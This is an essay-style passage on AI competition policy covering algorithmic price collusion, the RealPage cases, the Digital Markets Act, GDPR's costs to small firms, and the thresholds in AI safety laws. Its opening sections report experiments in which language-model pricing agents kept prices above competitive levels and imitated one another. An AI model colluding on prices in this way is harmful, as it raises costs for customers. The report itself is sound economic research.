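The main doubt about this experiment was that the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, or eight years at five minutes a period. They began to raise prices well before that, but few companies would tolerate years of random pricing.

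Language models remove this obstacle because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two of them set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each model received its production cost, the last 100 periods of prices and its own notes from the previous period. The researchers told the models to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest that they avoid competition.

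Prices rose above the competitive level in all the main comparisons, and small changes in wording affected them. Models told to avoid actions that "undermine profitability" charged more than models reminded that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues also replaced some models' notes with a warning about price wars, and those models then set higher prices, so fear of a price war, or at least text expressing it, was part of the cause. In a February 2026 repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The firms earned about 43% of the extra profit available from monopoly.

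Later experiments tested whether this still happens when the sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" seller was instructed to value future profits highly.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
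| Five patient language models | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |

High prices were hard to sustain when there were five sellers or when sellers used very different software. But mixing large and small models made little difference, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

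Whether AI models keep prices high also depends on how a company connects them to its pricing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where every customer buys from the cheapest. Models that chose one price each period, after seeing the full history of rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Models that saw only summaries and occasionally set probabilities over a range of prices moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An inspector who looked only at the model and its instructions would therefore miss part of the cause of high prices.

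Simulated markets leave out new entrants, changing products and managers who override the software, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites some evidence from real markets. In research on German petrol stations, margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. This fits the theory of retaliation, which requires two sellers able to respond.

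### The RealPage cases and new laws

American antitrust law punishes agreements, not separate decisions, so a seller can legally respond to its rivals' public prices even if everyone ends up charging more. A shopkeeper who lets a language model set prices may not know this is happening. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and its answer was no.

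The best-known legal cases involve conduct that is easier to prosecute. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and renters accused it of helping competing landlords raise rents together. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement to end its own lawsuit. The settlement would require RealPage to stop using competitors' confidential data to determine rents and to remove or redesign features that limit price cuts (Real Estate News, 2025). It includes no fine, according to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*.

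The renters' own case ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million, which a federal court in Tennessee approved in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented homes in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Several states are still pursuing RealPage and have told a court that its deal with the Justice Department doesn't end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

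State laws have gone further than the settlements. Since December 2025, New York has banned software that coordinates rents among landlords, whether it uses public or private data. Since January 2026, California has forbidden companies to coerce others into adopting prices recommended by an algorithm that competitors share.

These measures could also remove a benefit of pricing software. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes evidence that the software makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower them in a downturn. A landlord can get much of that benefit from its own vacancies and public listings, so banning the exchange of confidential data seems worth the loss. The ban also fits one finding of Keppo and colleagues, that unequal access to rivals' data weakened collusion. But it would not stop two language models from keeping prices high by tracking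 each other's public prices. A court would have no agreement to punish, and a rule against high prices as such would require officials to know the competitive price.

### Acting before a monopoly is established

Narechania and Sitaraman think antitrust lawsuits arrive too late, after a dominant company has entrenched itself. They want rules set in advance, drawn mainly from the law of railways, telephones and other utilities. A cloud company might have to offer every developer the same terms, make it easy to move to a competitor, or stay out of building models. In some cases regulators would control prices. Governments could also provide computing power as a public alternative.

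Critics say that AI changes too fast for such rules. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that its basic structure is stable, but this has been truer of chips and cloud computing than of models. A rule that forbids a cloud company to favour its own developer could work for years, but a regulated price for a model might be out of date within months.

The EU's Digital Markets Act already follows this approach for large online platforms. It aims to make digital markets "contestable", so that rivals can enter and challenge the leading company on merit, and "fair", so that the leading company doesn't use its position to impose lopsided terms on the businesses that depend on it. Both aims are part of the idea of open markets, and neither guarantees that a rival will keep its customers. The Act deliberately departs from equal rules by imposing its duties only on designated "gatekeepers". Google, for example,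 may not favour its own shopping service in its search results, but a small search engine may.

Under the Digital Markets Act, gatekeepers face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. The Act's reach into AI is less certain. It has no separate category for AI models, although it can cover them as part of a search engine or virtual assistant. In early 2024 Caffarra doubted that the Act would be adequate, partly because the Commission had not designated any cloud service. The inquiries into Amazon and Microsoft could lead to such a designation.

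Defenders of large AI companies argue that size lowers costs, but customers benefit from the saving only if something keeps the price down. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $10 a year to run for each customer, and 10 million people want to use one. A single developer spends $110 per customer in the first year. Five developers that split the market equally each spend $510 per customer, and if their models are alike, $4 billion of their combined training spending is duplicated. But if the single developer charges $600, customers would be better off with five rivals that charged $510.

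The other defence is that AI markets are still contested. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Google's own chips also give developers an alternative to Nvidia's. This is good evidence against price controls on models today, but weaker evidence of competition in the layers below, because competing developers can all depend on the same chipmaker. That is partly why Narechania and Sitaraman consider openly published models an imperfect substitute for other competition.

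More competition can also conflict with safety. A monopolist might release fewer dangerous products, just as a polluting monopolist emits less smoke because it produces less, but it would decide which products to release based on profit rather than risk. A government that wants both safety and low prices needs both a safety rule and competition law.

### Political power

Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about democracy, because a few AI companies could gain outsized influence over politics and the information people see. This influence would be separate from any effect on prices, and it would reach even people who never buy AI.

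Some of the damage fits the definition of an externality. Suppose a safety rule would cost a company $100 million a year and spare the public $400 million of harm, but the company defeats it by spending $10 million on lobbying. The public then bears a loss that it didn't agree to and that isn't reflected in the price of the company's product. A corrective tax would do little to fix this, because the company has just persuaded the officials who would have to set it.

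Suppose the company spends the same $10 million to pass a good rule. The public gains, so there is no external cost to tax. But something may still be wrong if the company could have got its way whether the rule was good or bad. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination. He argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind. On this view, the unequal power is wrong in itself, even when the results are good.

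Money from AI companies has reached both sides of the argument about regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. Someone who cares about political equality can object to both groups without first deciding which is right about policy, which someone who counts only external costs would have to do.

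Concentrated political power can be both an externality and a separate wrong, but treating it as a separate wrong is more useful for choosing remedies. Political spending limits and lobbying disclosure rules don't require officials to calculate the harm from each law that money has changed. But they restrict political speech, and American courts have struck down many spending limits for that reason.

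Competition law can only partly limit companies' political power. A few large companies can organise a lobbying campaign more easily than thousands of small ones, but grocers won protection through the Robinson–Patman Act even though their trade was full of small firms. Splitting a trillion-dollar company in two would leave two very rich companies that might want the same laws. Competition law would do more where a company's power comes from a government's dependence on it. If a government runs its tax office on one company's model and cannot easily switch, the company can extract favours by threatening to withdraw the model. A second supplier would weaken that threat, however much either company spent on elections.

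## Safety rules that favour large firms

A safety rule can also give a company market power, even if nobody designed the rule to protect that company. Suppose a rule makes every AI developer spend $2 million a year on audits, lawyers and paperwork. That is 20% of revenue for a firm earning $10 million and 0.04% for one earning $5 billion. The tax on smoke in the brick market did not have this effect, because each brickmaker paid in proportion to the number of loads it sold.

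If the small firm was earning $1.5 million a year in profit, it now loses $500,000 a year, so it closes unless it can raise its prices. Whether its closure is bad depends on how much harm the firm was doing. Suppose its customers gain $3 million a year compared with using the next best product, and the audits would prevent all the harm to outsiders.

| Net value per year | Product does $5 million of harm | Product does $500,000 of harm |
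|---|---|---|
| No audits | −$0.5 million | +$4 million |
| Firm must pay for audits, and closes | $0 | $0 |
| Government pays for audits | +$2.5 million | +$2.5 million |

Exempting the firm is the best policy if its product does little harm and the worst if it does a lot. If the product does a lot of harm, the best policy is for the government to require the audits and pay for them, because the firm ignores the $3 million benefit to its customers when it decides whether to close. These figures leave out the cost of raising taxes to pay for the audits.

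### What the EU's data protection law did to smaller firms

The best evidence on such costs comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people in the EU rights over their personal data, such as the right to see and delete it. Firms that handle this data, wherever they are based, must audit how they use it and often must appoint a data protection officer.

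Some of these costs grow with the firm. MIT Sloan cites surveys that put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and midsize firms and up to $70 million for large ones. But a firm that spends 41 times as much on compliance may have several hundred times the revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. Most of the apps that left had few users. The drop in new apps probably mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers' gains from apps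 would eventually be 32% lower, leaving aside any privacy benefits that users don't notice.

The study compared Google's app store before and after the law, with no comparison group of unaffected apps. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, think Google removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to work with recent versions of Android, and it later removed those whose developers had not updated them. The number of apps in its store fell by 116,654 on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. The number in Apple's store stayed about the same that spring.

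This objection is serious for the figure for exits but weaker for the fall in new apps, because the number of new apps in Apple's store also halved by late 2018. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. So the law deterred some developers, but nobody knows how much of the decline it caused.

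A fall in the number of apps doesn't show that large firms gained. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, looked for such gains among companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Throughout 2018, they used software to visit more than 27,000 websites as if from France and recorded which suppliers each site used. A week after the law took effect, sites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, especially Google and Facebook, so the market became 17% more concentrated.

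Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, although the advertising part of the market was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues trust the first week's figures most, because the industry was growing anyway and they had no clean control group. They did not observe prices, so they can't say whether Google or Facebook charged more. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so stricter enforcement might have had a longer effect.

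The websites chose to keep the large suppliers, perhaps because they trusted those suppliers to comply. Exempting small suppliers from the paperwork might therefore have helped them little. A hospital that is held responsible for the AI it uses may likewise prefer a developer with a long audit report, even if the law doesn't require one from a smaller developer.

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared 276,638 firms outside the EU according to how much their industries sell to European consumers. Profits at the more exposed technology firms fell by 2.1% while their sales did not change, which suggests that the law raised their costs. The effect faded after about a year. When they added European firms, smaller firms did worse than larger ones if size was measured by employees or assets, but not if it was measured by sales. They urge caution because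 their data contain too few small firms and because something other than the law may explain the pattern.

Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reports that many other studies find the law hurt smaller firms more. Researchers have measured the law's benefits much less. Polish students surveyed before it took effect valued four of its rights at a total of €6.50 a month. If all 450 million people in the EU valued them the same, that would be about €35 billion a year, but a survey of students is weak evidence for the whole population.

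*GDPR* (2025), by the French data regulator CNIL, notes that critics call the law both expensive and poorly enforced, and argues that both can't be true of the same country at the same time. But both can be true if careful firms pay to comply while others ignore the law. That would harm competition more than uniform costs would, because the firms that complied would be at a disadvantage.

AI laws are too new for similar studies. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the main New York and Illinois laws follow in January 2027. A 2021 study for the European Commission forecast that a company selling high-risk AI would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The annual cost alone would be about 7% of revenue for a firm earning €1 million.

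### Revenue and computation as thresholds

Lawmakers can exempt small firms from a safety rule by applying it only above a threshold, which could be based on revenue or on the computation used to train a model. Revenue indicates whether a firm can afford to comply, while training computation is a rough guide to how much harm the model could do.

| Threshold | Where it applies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
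| Annual revenue above $500 million | The heaviest duties in California and New York | Developers with plenty of capital and few sales |
| More than 10²⁶ operations in training | All frontier developers in California and New York | Capable models that cost little to train |
| More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The heaviest EU duties on general-purpose models | The same, unless the Commission intervenes |

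New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in all, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators replaced this test with California's revenue test, which also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Illinois's SB 315 also uses revenue to decide who faces its heaviest duties, which will include annual independent audits from 2028.

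The old test was better at covering well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that can afford both a dangerous training run and a safety team, but it counts as small under a revenue test.

Revenue is still useful in these laws because it only determines which developers face the heaviest duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, but does not count firms that only use or build on other companies' models as frontier developers. However, the law firm Davis Polk notes that New York also reserves the related civil enforcement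 for large developers.

Penalties can favour large firms too. The same amendment cut New York's maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a firm with $5 billion in revenue, the new maximum is 0.02% of revenue. If compliance costs $2 million, the fine for a first violation costs less than complying. GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, or $200 million for the same firm.

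For now, a computation threshold covers only developers that can afford expensive training runs. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, while a run of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. If chips become ten times cheaper to use, a firm with $14 million to spend will be able to cross the American threshold of 10²⁶. If legislators leave the threshold unchanged, it will gradually cover smaller firms, while better training methods will let developers stay below it and still build models as capable as those that once exceeded it.

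The EU partly addresses this problem. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that level if it is unusually capable. This approach matches regulation to potential harm more closely than a fixed threshold does, but it gives officials more discretion, which firms may try to influence.

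### A small developer with a capable open model

Suppose a developer with $10 million in revenue trains a model partly on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. The training takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $7 million at the prices above. The new model is nearly as capable as the larger one, and the developer publishes its weights.

Neither California's law nor New York's covers this developer, because it used too little computation. New York's original law included distilled models that cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra, but the developer would still have been exempt from the law's duties because it spent less than $100 million in total. In the EU, the heaviest duties would apply to the model only if the Commission decided they should.

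Yet the possible harm doesn't depend on the developer's revenue. If the model adds the one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a pandemic considered earlier, the expected harm is $160 million a year. Spending $2 million on tests and changes that halve the risk would be well worth it, even though that is a fifth of the developer's revenue. Liability would do little to encourage this spending, because the developer could never pay for the damage from a pandemic.

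This developer should therefore have to test its model, but it need not pay the whole cost. Government institutes in the United States and Britain already test AI models. They could test a small developer's model for free before its release, and the government could charge larger developers a fee. The free test would cost the government little compared with the possible harm, and a small developer could no longer say that it can't afford one.

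AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that exempting cheap models creates a "regulatory cliff" for open developers. Once an open model is too expensive to be exempt, its developer may be liable for what strangers do with it, even though the developer can't monitor or withdraw it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can comply much more easily. The article would accept requiring developers to get outside testing, share the results with government institutes, and explain in writing their decision to release a model.

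That is close to what the small developer needs. The disagreement is about what to do if the tests suggest danger without proving it. The AI Frontiers article argues that governments should have firm evidence before restricting a release, and warns that otherwise everyone will have to rent capable AI from a few companies. That would be a real drawback, but some of the disadvantage to open developers reflects a real difference in risk. The article also relied on the view that even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage, which was easier to believe in August 2025, before hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations.

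### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have long suspected that large AI companies want rules to shut out smaller ones. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* described this argument in November 2023, when President Biden had just ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Critics called the threshold arbitrary. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California and New York use the same threshold.

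In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser who later called Amodei's 2026 proposals regulatory capture, said Anthropic was spreading fear to win rules that would damage start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts companies earning less than $500 million from its heaviest duties.

That is a good answer for start-ups, but it doesn't cover rivals large enough to face the same rules. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a capability measure and its closest rival scores 80. If a law lets every developer improve by at most 10 points a year, the rival can never catch up while the leader keeps improving at that rate. If the law instead stops anyone from going above 110 this year, the rival can close most of the gap. Both laws slow the most capable AI equally, but only the first preserves the leader's advantage. Sacks's objection is therefore worth raising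 against some speed limits, but it doesn't show that all of them are regulatory capture.

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) makes the broader objection that governments have worse incentives than AI companies. Most victims of a global catastrophe would live outside any one country, and many would be too young to vote or not yet born, so politicians gain little by protecting them and more from military power and favours to organised groups. Tabarrok's example is nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power stations while racing to build weapons.

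He also warns that successful campaigns can backfire. American environmentalists won a 1970 law requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. Tabarrok says the law now obstructs wind and solar farms while exempting some oil and gas projects. An AI law that required permits could backfire in the same way.

In the discussion below the essay, Tabarrok added that companies are better than governments at planning ahead. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the farm's price. But the price doesn't fall if the farmer poisons a river that only the neighbours use. The case for AI safety rules is based on that kind of harm.

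Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong but think the alternative is worse, as when a surgeon operates on a patient who will probably die without treatment. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted this reasoning because, if people exaggerate the danger, desperate measures could do more damage than the problem, for instance by helping a government become totalitarian. He also thought supporters had written too little about how capture might make AI more dangerous.

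Kokotajlo shared the worry about capture and said it was part of why he left OpenAI. He supported only some kinds of new AI regulation. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems will behave as intended. At the other extreme, he suggested a single international project for the most advanced research. He thought a complete pause would be harder for companies to manipulate than a complicated set of rules.

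His minimum proposal is less open to Tabarrok's objections than a permit system would be. Officials who can only demand information can't refuse a newcomer, and publishing a document costs much less than waiting for permission. But disclosure alone may not prevent much harm, since a company can publish a vague plan and carry on as before. Tabarrok's argument is a reason to choose rules that officials can't easily misuse, and to judge those rules by their results.

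### A test for protective rules

Anyone judging a proposed safety rule can ask three questions.

- Does the duty follow the harm, so that activities with the same risk face the same duty?
- May firms meet it by any effective means?
- Would the rule still be justified if no rival benefited?

| Rule | Follows the harm | Any effective means | Justified without a gain to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers on all new coal plants | Only partly, since some coal is cleaner | No | Doubtful, since cleaner coal cost less |
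| Ban on AI therapy | Only partly, since chatbots differ | No | Depends on how well testing would work |
| Safety tests for all highly capable models | Yes | Yes, if the tests measure results | Yes, if the risk is serious |
| Safety tests only above $500 million in revenue | No | Yes, if the tests measure results | Yes, but it misses small developers |

The second question needs care when applied to open models. A rule requiring every developer to monitor its users would make it impossible to publish weights, but a rule that a model must not give useful help with biological weapons would let an open developer try other safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. If no safeguard works, the developer can't publish because of the risk, not because of its business model.

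To apply the third question, suppose a rule costs developers $100 million a year, prevents $60 million of harm and moves $200 million of profit from small firms to large ones. The large firms may call it a success, but the $200 million is only a transfer between firms, so the rule has a net cost of $40 million. If it prevented $300 million of harm, it would be worth having even though the large firms gained just as much. So a company's gain from a rule is a reason to check the rule's costs and benefits rather than to reject it.

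The figures may come from companies that stand to gain from the rule, because they know the most about their own models. Legislators can ask those companies to support a version of the rule that keeps the protection but removes their advantage, which a company that mainly wants safer AI has little reason to refuse. For example, large developers could fund free government testing for small ones.
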